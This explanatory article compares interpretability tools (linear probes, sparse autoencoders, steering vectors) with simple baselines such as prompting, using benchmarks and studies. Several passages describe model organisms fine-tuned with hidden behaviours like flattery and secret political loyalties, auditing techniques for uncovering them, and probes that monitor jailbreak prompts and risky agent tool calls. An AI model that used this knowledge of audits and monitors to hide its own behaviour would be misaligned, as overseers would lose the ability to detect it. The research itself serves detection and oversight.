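# Simple baselines and complex alignment tools: which still work on realistic models

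## What counts as a simple baseline, a complex tool and a realistic test?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. It computes long lists of numbers to turn its input into output. Interpretability researchers try to understand these numbers, and build tools that read or edit them, hoping to catch things that the model's words may not reveal, such as a hidden aim or the real cause of a mistake.

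To find out whether a tool works, researchers need a case where they already know the right answer. They often create one by training a model to misbehave in a chosen way, then check whether the tool finds the misbehavior. Several tools have done well on such tests. But since early 2025, a number of groups have compared the tools with much simpler methods, such as a well-written prompt or a basic classifier, and have often found that the simpler methods did as well or better, particularly on models that nobody had altered for the test. What to conclude from these results depends on what counts as simple, what counts as realistic, and what resources each method was given.

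### Activations, and four things to do with them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the activations. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes them as a "residual stream" that runs from the first layer to the last, with each layer reading from it and writing to it. A token's activation can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "The bank was steep", for example, the activation at "bank" cannot reflect "steep". Many tools therefore read the activation at the last token of a passage, which can reflect the whole passage.

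Most of the tools rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Here, h denotes an activation and w denotes a direction.

A linear probe is a classifier that learns w from labelled examples:

p = sigmoid(w · h)

The dot product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1 that the concept is present. Training adjusts w until these probabilities fit the labels, and it needs very little data. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models, used 144 examples per concept. A language model generated them for less than $0.00006 each, so a full training set cost under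 a cent.

The difference-in-means vector does without training altogether. It is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that do not:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The same w · h then gives a detection score. Either kind of direction can also change what a model does. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

h → h + αw

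The number α sets the strength, and someone has to choose it. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model stops following its instructions. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept. For example, if a model has two numbers per activation, and its activations average (3, 1) on texts about baseball and (1, 1) on other texts, then w = (2, 0). Steering with α = 1.5 then moves an activation of (1, 4) to (4, 4).

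The fourth tool is a good deal more elaborate. A model seems to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, which it can do only if the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it means that no single entry of h has a clean meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation as a handful of active features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the activation from them. In the form that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give, with the letters changed to match those above:

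encoder: f = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

decoder: ĥ = Df + b

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f)

The SAE learns the matrices E and D and the vectors b and c. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first part of the loss penalizes poor reconstruction, the second, S(f), penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the standard version, S(f) is the sum of the absolute values in f. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

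Despite the extra machinery of an SAE, each row of E works as a probe direction and each column of D as a steering direction. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore treat an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. The labels are added later, usually by another language model that reads the passages on which a feature is active and proposes a description. The main attraction of an SAE is that it may turn up a concept nobody had in mind, whereas a probe can find only a concept that someone thought to look for. However, an SAE requires a large training run and a large dictionary, and its labels may be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs with between 16,000 and a million features.

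### Two contrasts that do not line up

Debates about these tools tend to run together two questions: whether a method is simple, and whether it looks inside the model.

Tools also differ in the access they need. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train the model further. Some forms of access fall between the two, such as seeing the probability of each next token. A white-box tool needs the activations or weights, while a black-box tool works through text alone.

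Black-box methods include more than ordinary chat. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for auditors to find, also counts prefilling and persona sampling as black-box. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue. In persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A normal chat window doesn't allow either technique, but both work without reading or changing the model's activations.

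Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access allows much more scrutiny than black-box access. This claim about access is hard to dispute, since someone who has the weights can still prompt the model. But any particular white-box tool may not help, because using it takes time and attention and its results can be misleading.

"Simple" here means that a method makes few assumptions about how the model works and needs little tuning or compute. In its position paper, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends first trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and building something new only once these have failed. Steering and probing both need the model's activations, so a simple method can be white-box. A linear probe, for example, is as white-box as an SAE but is among the simplest methods.

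| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | linear probe; difference-in-means vector, for detection or steering | SAE; activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) |
| **Black-box** | a well-written prompt; repeated sampling; prefilling | a second model that writes and runs many varied prompts for the auditor |

So when an SAE loses to a probe, the result counts against the SAE's complexity but not against examining the model's internals, whereas a loss to a prompt might count against either.

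Whether a tool counts as simple also depends on what the user already has. Google DeepMind points out that a tool that takes many resources to build may take few to use for someone who already has it, and its researchers have released ready-made SAEs for the company's open Gemma models. Prompting similarly works as well as it does because the developer spent heavily on training the model to follow instructions, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that it can look like an unfair baseline for that reason. This objection has some merit if the aim is to learn how well a method has captured a concept, but it is much weaker for someone who only wants to change the model's behavior, because the developer has already done the instruction training.

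### From toy data to models in use

A testbed is a model or task with a known right answer. Researchers can get that answer in several ways, and usually the more certain they are of it, the less the test resembles real use.

The most artificial tests use no language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate fake activations by adding together known directions. There are 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some tend to occur together, and some are arranged in hierarchies. They can then compare the directions an SAE has learned with the true ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data, on the grounds that an SAE's true quality can be computed only on synthetic models. Such toy data is more informative when a tool fails than when it succeeds. The data obeys the linear representation hypothesis by construction, so an SAE that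 fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

The next step up is a real model in which experimenters have planted a behaviour, called a model organism after the animals used in biology. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 research proposal from Anthropic, argued for building such models, partly to learn how dangerous behaviour might arise and partly to test interpretability tools. The usual method is narrow fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on data that concentrates on the one behaviour. The data can be generated documents that describe the model as having the behaviour (synthetic-document fine-tuning, or SDF) or conversations in which the behaviour occurs (transcript distillation, or TD). Sheshadri and colleagues used both methods to plant 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties, in Meta's open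 model Llama 3.3 70B. They used 40,000 documents per behaviour for SDF and 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary, for TD. A third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other.

Experimenters also need to know how strongly a model has learned its planted behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a quirk expression rate, the share of relevant prompts on which the model shows that behaviour. One of the paper's organisms brings up submarines when the conversation turns to the military. A version that did so every time would probably be easier to catch with any tool than one that did so only occasionally, so a fair comparison has to match the rates.

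The main worry about model organisms made by narrow fine-tuning is that developers don't train the models they release this way. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, suspect that narrow fine-tuning makes the planted subject unusually prominent in the model's activations, even where it is irrelevant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) raises the same doubt about whether such organisms are realistic. If they are not, the flaw could help tools that read activations the most.

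A third kind of test studies the ordinary behaviour of an unaltered model. It is hard to find a right answer to check against in these tests. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, get one by experiment. They find odd replies that released models give to real users' prompts, edit the prompt, sample 30 new replies and count how often the oddity returns. A tool is useful if it helps someone predict which edits change that count. This kind of test also includes comparisons of probes and SAEs on unaltered models, where labelled text supplies the right answers, although the text may be artificial. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, including one of newspaper headlines labelled by whether they ran on the front page. Wu and colleagues had a language model write their passages to order.

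The last kind of test uses a model that is already serving users or is about to. For example, Anthropic used a steering vector on Claude Sonnet 4.5 while auditing it before release. Nothing about such a case is artificial, but there are no known correct answers to check the results against, and usually only the developer has access to the model's activations.

Most published comparisons use either planted behaviours or the ordinary behaviour of open models, because toy data reveals too little about language models and outsiders cannot inspect the internals of the models that companies sell. Google DeepMind's team requires stronger justification for work on toy models and model organisms, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that do not generalise. Anthropic's 2023 proposal used a different scale of realism, based on how much help a model needed to misbehave. It ranged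 from explicitly training the model to misbehave to misbehaviour that occurred despite training against it.

### Uplift, and who pays for the tool

Researchers usually measure a tool by its uplift, which is how much better an investigator does with it than without it on the same budget. The investigator is now often a language model, called an investigator agent, that questions the target and decides when to use a tool.

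Whether a tool appears to help can depend on whether the baseline gets the same budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor who can ask a model 20 questions identifies its hidden behaviour in 60% of cases, and that adding a new tool raises this to 70%, an uplift of ten points. If running the tool and reading its output uses as much of the budget as ten more questions, the fair comparison is with an auditor who asks 30 questions without the tool. If that auditor succeeds in 72% of cases, the tool's uplift is minus two points. Sample size matters too. With 100 audits in each condition, the standard error on the difference between two such rates is between six and seven points, so even the ten-point gain would be weak evidence. With 1,000 audits in each, the standard error falls to about two points, which would make the ten-point gain solid evidence but leave the two-point deficit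 indistinguishable from no difference.

Researchers have not settled on one way to count the resources a tool uses. Sheshadri and colleagues stop their agent after 25,000 tokens of its own output and do not count what the tools return, so a tool can produce pages of material while using little of the limit. The same rule applies to black-box tools that call a second model to write prompts, so it does not favour white-box tools as such. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gives its agent 15 turns, and each request to a white-box tool uses two. Kantamneni and colleagues do not use an investigator. They test whether someone who picks the best of a set of standard classifiers by validation score would do better on fresh data if SAE-based probes were added to the set. This comes closest to the decision a practitioner faces, but it works only where a tool's output is a prediction that can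 be scored.

### A lost advantage and one that never existed

The claim that complex tools fail on realistic models can mean two things. A tool may have had a real advantage on the testbed and lost it in a more realistic setting, or it may never have had an advantage over a good baseline and only seemed to because it was originally compared with a poor one.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs at first looked promising for jobs such as spotting faulty datasets, but simple methods gave similar results once the researchers improved them, although the models and tasks were no more realistic than before. Karvonen and colleagues' result looks more like a lost advantage, because three tools that had helped auditors find planted behaviours did not improve predictions of the ordinary behaviour of released models.

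The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a tool beats strong baselines on testbeds but not on realistic models, either the testbeds are at fault or the tool depends on something that only testbeds have. If it never beat strong baselines, better testbeds will not help, and researchers should have worked harder on their baselines. Telling these cases apart requires testing the same tool against the same strong baseline, on the same task, in both kinds of model. Few studies do this. Even Karvonen and colleagues' comparison changes the task along with the model. One task is to name a hidden behaviour and the other is to predict what an edited prompt will do, and a tool could be good at the first and useless for the second on any model.

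## Do sparse autoencoders detect concepts better than linear probes?

Linear probes take little compute and are often accurate, so an SAE is only worth using if it offers something more. Researchers hoped SAEs would help when labelled examples are scarce, which is where probes are weakest. An activation in a mid-sized model has thousands of entries, and a probe learns a weight for each one. With only 20 labelled examples, countless settings of the weights will sort those 20 correctly, and most of them depend on incidental details of those texts. The probe then classifies its training examples perfectly but fails on new text, which is called overfitting.

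An SAE could help by limiting the patterns a classifier can learn. If one SAE feature is active on text about basketball and another on text about baseball, a classifier that may use only a handful of features can fit fewer accidental correlations in the training data. The benefit should be largest when examples are scarce, when some labels are wrong, or when the classifier has to work on texts unlike its training data.

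The drawback is that, in practice, SAE features leave out some of the information in the activation. They can't add any, because the SAE computes them from the activation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give this as a reason why SAEs might be worse than probes at detection. A classifier built on SAE features does better only if the benefit of the narrower choice outweighs the lost information.

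### Adding SAEs to a practitioner's toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues measured this trade-off on their 113 datasets. Each dataset is a yes-or-no classification task, such as deciding whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a tweet sounds happy, or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran their main experiments on Google's Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope, a set of ready-made SAEs from Google DeepMind, and then repeated the core ones on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In both models, they read the activation at the last token of each text.

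To build an SAE probe, they first scored every feature by how much its average value differed between the two kinds of training text:

sᵢ = |mean(fᵢ⁺) − mean(fᵢ⁻)|

Here fᵢ⁺ and fᵢ⁻ are the values of feature i on the positive and negative examples. They kept the k features with the largest scores (usually k = 16 or 128) and trained a linear probe on those alone.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out that features differ in scale, so this scoring rule can give a high score to a feature with large values that separates the classes badly. They add that Kantamneni and colleagues themselves found that correcting for scale helps when k is below 32 but is unnecessary above that. The rule may therefore have made the 16-feature probes less accurate, but probably not the 128-feature ones.

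The baselines were five standard methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), logistic regression on a compressed version of the activation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The researchers tried ten settings of each.

The researchers simulated a practitioner who must choose a method before seeing the test data, an approach they call the "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best baseline on the test data would be misleading, because someone who tries enough probes will find one that does well by luck.

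For each dataset, they train all the baselines and score them on validation examples, which they have held back from training. The score is the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on a separate test set. Then they add the SAE probes to the quiver, pick again by validation AUC, and record the test AUC of the new pick. The value of having SAEs is the difference:

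gain = test AUC of the pick with SAEs − test AUC of the pick without

The gain can be negative. In a hypothetical example, the best baseline is logistic regression, with a validation AUC of 0.90 and a test AUC of 0.89, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 in validation but 0.87 on the test. A practitioner who has SAEs picks the SAE probe for its higher validation AUC and gets a test AUC 0.02 lower than the baseline's.

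With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly when SAE probes were added to the available methods. This was not very surprising, since narrowing what a probe can choose from matters little when there are many examples. So the researchers made the task harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, flipped up to half of the training labels, and, on eight datasets, tested on a different kind of text from the one used in training.

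SAEs brought no average improvement at any level of data scarcity, class imbalance or label noise, on either Gemma or Llama. The practitioner with SAEs picked them fairly often, for up to 40 datasets in some conditions, but this did not improve test results on average. Some of those picks are weak evidence for SAEs, because many methods score perfectly in validation when there are only a handful of examples, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. For label noise, the validation labels were wrong too, so the researchers could not use the quiver and instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

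A more serious objection is that testing only one layer could hurt SAEs more than the baselines. Every dataset was tested on layer 20 of Gemma because the baselines did best there on average. But a model may represent a concept in one or two clean features at one layer and spread it over many at another. Where the concept is spread out, an ordinary probe can still combine hundreds of weak signals, while a probe restricted to 16 SAE features cannot. A fairer comparison would let every method use a range of layers. It is unclear how much this would change the results. It might well reverse the result on some datasets, but to change the overall result, SAE probes would need to gain more from the extra layers than the baselines did.

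Better SAEs might also help, though there was little sign of this by early 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues used the smaller Gemma-2-2B to compare eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a perfect list of the model's true features might give only a mild advantage over an ordinary probe. A poor result on this test is therefore stronger evidence against using SAEs as classifiers than evidence that they failed to find the right features.

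Later work on other data mostly agrees. Wu and colleagues' AxBench, which uses passages written for the benchmark, also ranked SAEs below simple probes at detection. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) compares detectors that each use a single number, either one SAE feature or one coordinate of the SAE's input. Both were chosen by the same procedure on 600 labelled texts. On 1,200 new texts, the input coordinates were the better detectors.

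*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a partial exception. An SAE's encoder produces all its features in one quick pass, whereas a method called DL-FISTA searches for a good sparse combination separately for each text. On eight datasets, with Gemma-2-2B, classifiers built on DL-FISTA's features averaged 92.38%, against 92.21% for probes on raw activations, and did better on six of the eight. SAE features never beat the raw activations. This suggests that sparse features don't have to do worse than raw activations, and that the SAE's quick encoder may be part of the problem. However, DL-FISTA's average gain was only 0.17 percentage points, and it required a separate search for every text.

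### When the evidence is spread over a passage

Kantamneni and colleagues' main results all come from the last token. This could understate what SAEs can do, because a long prompt may mention something dangerous in the middle and end with "thank you". In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues had reported preliminary results from Anthropic in which SAEs did well on this kind of problem (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*).

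They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. As input, they used each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, a step called max-pooling. With max-pooling, SAE features beat raw activations on all of their synthetic datasets, but on prompts written by people, using the last token instead worked better. The researchers suspected that max-pooling had overfitted to the synthetic data, since it gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt.

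Max-pooling suits an SAE much better than it suits raw activations. If an SAE feature represents pathogens, its maximum shows whether pathogens came up at all. The maximum of a single entry in a raw activation shows very little, because the entry has no such clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues max-pooled the raw activations too, so their baseline was weak despite the equal treatment. They suggested that context-dependent pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

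Kantamneni and colleagues built such a baseline. Where h_t is the activation at token t, their attention-pooled probe computes

score = Σ_t a_t (v · h_t), with a_t = softmax_t(q · h_t)

The probe learns two directions. The first, q, determines how much weight a_t each token receives, and the softmax makes the weights add up to one. The second, v, scores each token for the concept, as an ordinary probe does. The probe can give most of its weight to the middle of a prompt if that is where the evidence is.

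SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both they and the baseline used only the last token. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when they could use max-pooling and the baseline still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use attention pooling and validation scores decided which kind of pooling each side used. On a hate-speech dataset, for example, the last-token probe scored an AUC of 0.722, the best SAE probe 0.788 and the attention-pooled probe 0.812.

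These percentages rest on few cases. The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets but lists scores for 46, and the three rates match one, nine and four wins out of 46. The improved baseline therefore removed about five SAE wins. This shows that most of the apparent gain came from pooling, which an ordinary probe can also do, but it doesn't rule out a real SAE advantage on certain kinds of data. On tweets expressing happiness, the best SAE probe and the attention-pooled probe scored almost the same, 0.853 and 0.851.

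It also does not settle what happened in Bricken and colleagues' original experiment, because Kantamneni and colleagues did not have the biological-weapons data. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing every conflict between SAE studies to pooling alone, since the studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines. Studies also vary in whether they reduce each feature to on or off. Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they did this with their pooled SAE probes.

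### When the new texts look different

The case for SAEs seemed strongest when test data differed from training data. A probe might learn that harmful requests in its training set tend to be short, and fail on long ones. A classifier that relies on a feature for danger should be less prone to this error. Early evidence was encouraging here too. When Bricken and colleagues translated one of their synthetic datasets into several languages and encodings, the SAE-based classifier reached an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the classifier using raw activations.

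Kantamneni and colleagues found instead that logistic regression generally held up better than the SAE probe on their eight shifted datasets. These involved translation, altered spellings of names, cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and deliberately difficult versions of two language tests. One SAE feature shows why. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", did not indicate this limitation.

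The researchers also checked whether the SAE probes had relied on irrelevant features. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank the features by relevance, based on their descriptions, and dropped the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on two of three datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than it had fallen because of the shift in the data. However, the comparison did not quite show SAEs at their best, because the researchers chose an SAE with ready-made descriptions, although SAEs with more active features per token generally made better probes.

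In a study published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to what a developer would want. They trained probes to recognise harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Jailbreaks are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

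The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a set of test prompts for safety research, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers wrapped some harmful requests in four kinds of jailbreak, such as role play or a string of machine-generated characters. They also made harmful-looking prompts innocent, such as by asking the model only to count the words in them. The shifted test set drew on different sources, with two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks, which were to put the text in capitals and to list synonyms for its key words. The training set had 4,046 examples and the shifted test set had 3,850.

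A linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on training and validation data and over 0.999 on the shifted test set of unseen jailbreaks. The SAE probes did worse. A probe that used a single feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features fitted it well and was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but did worse on the unseen jailbreaks. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to generalize better to these than the linear probe.

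They considered that the Gemma Scope SAEs might be poorly suited to chat, since these had been trained on the general text used to pretrain language models. Training them further on conversations helped, but closed only about half of the gap.

To measure how much the missing information mattered, the researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, so that sparsity no longer limited the classifier. Using the reconstructions lowered AUC by at most 0.0024 on familiar kinds of data. On the unseen jailbreaks, it lowered AUC by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones, and the share of harmful–harmless pairs that the probe ranked the wrong way round rose from under 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20. The information that the SAE leaves out seems to matter very little on familiar data but much more on new kinds of text, where SAEs were supposed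 to help.

Smith and colleagues give two possible reasons for the SAE's weaker performance. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would struggle. Or the SAE may have failed to learn the right concepts, which better training could fix. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. The ordinary probe also scored nearly perfectly, so this task could show only whether SAEs match it.

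The set-up put SAEs at a disadvantage in one way. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated the two classes very well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar giveaways before running the comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited from data that an SAE had helped to clean.

The team announced that it would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. Its own probing results alone would not have been enough to prompt this decision, but others, including Kantamneni and colleagues, had also reported negative findings, and there were few convincing successes. The team still kept SAEs as one tool among several, and some of its members later released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports 34 SAEs for the four-billion-parameter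 version of Gemma 3, one for each layer.

### Giving up accuracy for features people can read

Even if SAE probes are less accurate, they might still be useful because their parts have labels. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) make this case for AI agents, which carry out tasks in steps and can call external tools such as a search engine, calculator or email program. The two researchers, from the bank Barclays, wanted to tell from a model's activations just before each step whether it needed a tool and how risky the next tool call would be.

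The probes were trained on a collection of multi-step agent records from Nvidia, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. The probes were then applied unchanged to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark with a different format.

| Share of correct predictions | Gemma 3 27B: raw / SAE | GPT-OSS 20B: raw / SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, held-out Nvidia data | 81.0% / 71.4% | 81.8% / 75.3% |
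| Risk level, held-out Nvidia data | 96.3% / 88.5% | 94.0% / 90.3% |
| Tool needed, BFCL | 81.9% / 77.7% | 84.7% / 87.6% |
| Risk level, BFCL | 52.9% / 43.7% | 52.2% / 46.6% |

On the held-out Nvidia data, probes on raw activations beat SAE probes on every measure that Tatsat and Shater report. The objection about fixing a single layer is weaker here because the SAE probes used six layers of GPT-OSS and four of Gemma. On BFCL, the SAE probe did better in one of four comparisons. Tatsat and Shater draw no general conclusion from the BFCL results because they cover only a limited part of the benchmark.

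The SAE results for risk are weaker than they look because most tool calls in the Nvidia data are low-risk, such as looking something up. In the set used to score the SAE probes, always answering "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time for GPT-OSS and 86.7% for Gemma. The SAE probes improved on this by less than two percentage points.

Tatsat and Shater accept that raw probes predict better. They keep the SAE because a bank may have to explain after the fact why a monitor raised an alarm, and a raw probe gives only a score. With an SAE, an auditor can see which features contributed and how they are labelled. This looks promising for the risk probe on Gemma, whose strongest features have labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". The features that best predict the need for a tool are harder to use, with labels that include "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language"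 and "high-freq common words, punctuation".

The number of features needed to explain a decision also varies by model. In a test on ten steps, removing the top ten features reversed four of the GPT-OSS probe's decisions. For Gemma, removing the top 200 reversed only one, so an auditor would have to read a very long list. Tatsat and Shater do not test whether auditors diagnose failures better with the features than without them, so the loss of up to ten points of accuracy is better established than the benefit to the bank.

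A developer could also use the raw probe to flag activations and the SAE to investigate them. The SAE's features would describe the activation but might not exactly explain the raw probe's decision. The developer would still keep the raw probe's accuracy.

### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

The broadest defence of SAEs is that detection is the wrong test. Peng and colleagues distinguish between acting on a known concept, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, and discovering an unknown one, such as what the headlines that attract the most clicks have in common. An SAE should do better than a probe at discovery because it already provides thousands of candidate concepts.

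Their best evidence is an experiment by Movva and colleagues (2025), some of whom also wrote *Position*. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the features that best predicted how many clicks each headline received, and had a language model describe each feature in words. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. The baselines either selected directly from the text representations, without an SAE, or used a different approach, such as asking a language model for hypotheses or counting word sequences. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful.

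Here the SAE method does better than several alternatives, including a prompt. It also avoids the main weakness of SAE probes. Once a hypothesis is in words, researchers can relabel the headlines and test it without the SAE, so it does little harm if a feature misses some examples. But the experiment uses text to study the world, not a language model's hidden behaviour. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer, using SAEs to find differences between the answers of different models. It finds, for example, that Grok-4 asks users for clarification more often than GPT-5. However, a reader could in principle notice this difference from the models' answers alone.

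In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicts errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passes the paper's tests for that property. However, the SAE has separate features for clean and auxiliary detector activity, while principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation without labels, merges the two.

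SAEs also need to be compared with strong baselines as tools for discovery, and such comparisons have reduced their advantage in at least two cases. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, even when a well-known grammar dataset labeled them correct. Many of those labels proved to be wrong. Another feature showed that, in a dataset for telling AI-written text from human text, the AI passages usually ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers later got both insights from logistic regression. For the second, they ran the trained classifier over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

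The two methods are still not equal, because the researchers found both problems with the SAE first and then looked for a simpler method that could have found them. Knowing the answer makes that search much easier. Smith and colleagues found the question marks in their own data with an SAE. They thought simpler methods could plausibly have worked given more time, but were not sure they would have noticed the problem without either an SAE or reading the data by hand. An ordinary classifier also combines everything it has learned into a single direction, so the most important giveaway may hide the second or third.

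Bricken and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons. In their training data, an SAE feature for academic formatting instructions was correlated with harmlessness. They wrote three endings that activated this feature, such as a request for an abstract and keywords, and added each to 300 harmful prompts. The SAE-based classifier and the one using raw activations both misclassified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Endings suggested by the raw activations, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", caused far fewer errors. The SAE had therefore exposed a flaw in both classifiers. However, the baseline was again weak because it used individual entries of the activation. Kantamneni and colleagues' method, which runs the whole classifier over unrelated text, might have done better.

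Features that look interpretable would not be enough to show that SAEs have an advantage over probes, since even SAEs trained on randomly initialised models produce them. A fair test would give two groups the same amount of time to examine an unfamiliar dataset with several hidden flaws, and let only one group use an SAE. If that group found more flaws, SAEs would have an advantage that better probes could not remove.

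## Does prompting control a model better than editing its activations?

These tools are used for control as well as detection, such as making a model discuss a subject, drop a habit or tell the truth. A direction that separates two kinds of text may have little effect when someone adds it to the activations, so steering has to be tested separately. Prompting is the obvious baseline, since anyone who can edit a model's activations can also just tell the model what to do.

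### Five hundred concepts and one score

Wu and colleagues designed AxBench to compare methods on both jobs. They used two layers of each of the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope features, so the SAEs nominally had a feature for every concept. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the Gemma model generated 72 ordinary responses. The supervised methods learned from these examples.

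In the steering test, each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ten everyday instructions. For example, the model might have to explain how to boil an egg while mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. If a method had an adjustable strength, the researchers picked the best of 14 settings on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short prompt about each concept, which the researchers put before the instruction.

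GPT-4o-mini also acted as judge. It gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how closely it related to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any rating is 0

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. An answer rated 2, 2 and 0 scores zero, although its ordinary average is 1.33, while one rated 1 on all three counts scores 1. Complete failure on one count therefore lowers the score much more than moderate weakness on all three. Steering can fail completely by being too weak, so that the answer is good but leaves out the concept, or too strong, so that the answer includes the concept but is incoherent.

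| Method | Steering, average | Steering, 9B (layers 20 / 31) | Steering, 2B (layers 10 / 20) | Detection, average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 / 1.072 | 0.698 / 0.731 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 / 0.764 | 0.701 / 0.722 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | – | 0.637 / 0.714 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 / 0.580 | 0.637 / 0.641 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 / 0.401 | 0.633 / 0.509 | 0.938 |
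| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.322 / 0.158 | 0.297 / 0.178 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.191 / 0.140 | 0.177 / 0.151 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 / 0.099 | 0.095 / 0.091 | 0.940 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weights. LoReFT instead trains a small edit to the activations. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but the tool is also an activation edit, and it was the runner-up to prompting. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single direction for both detection and steering.

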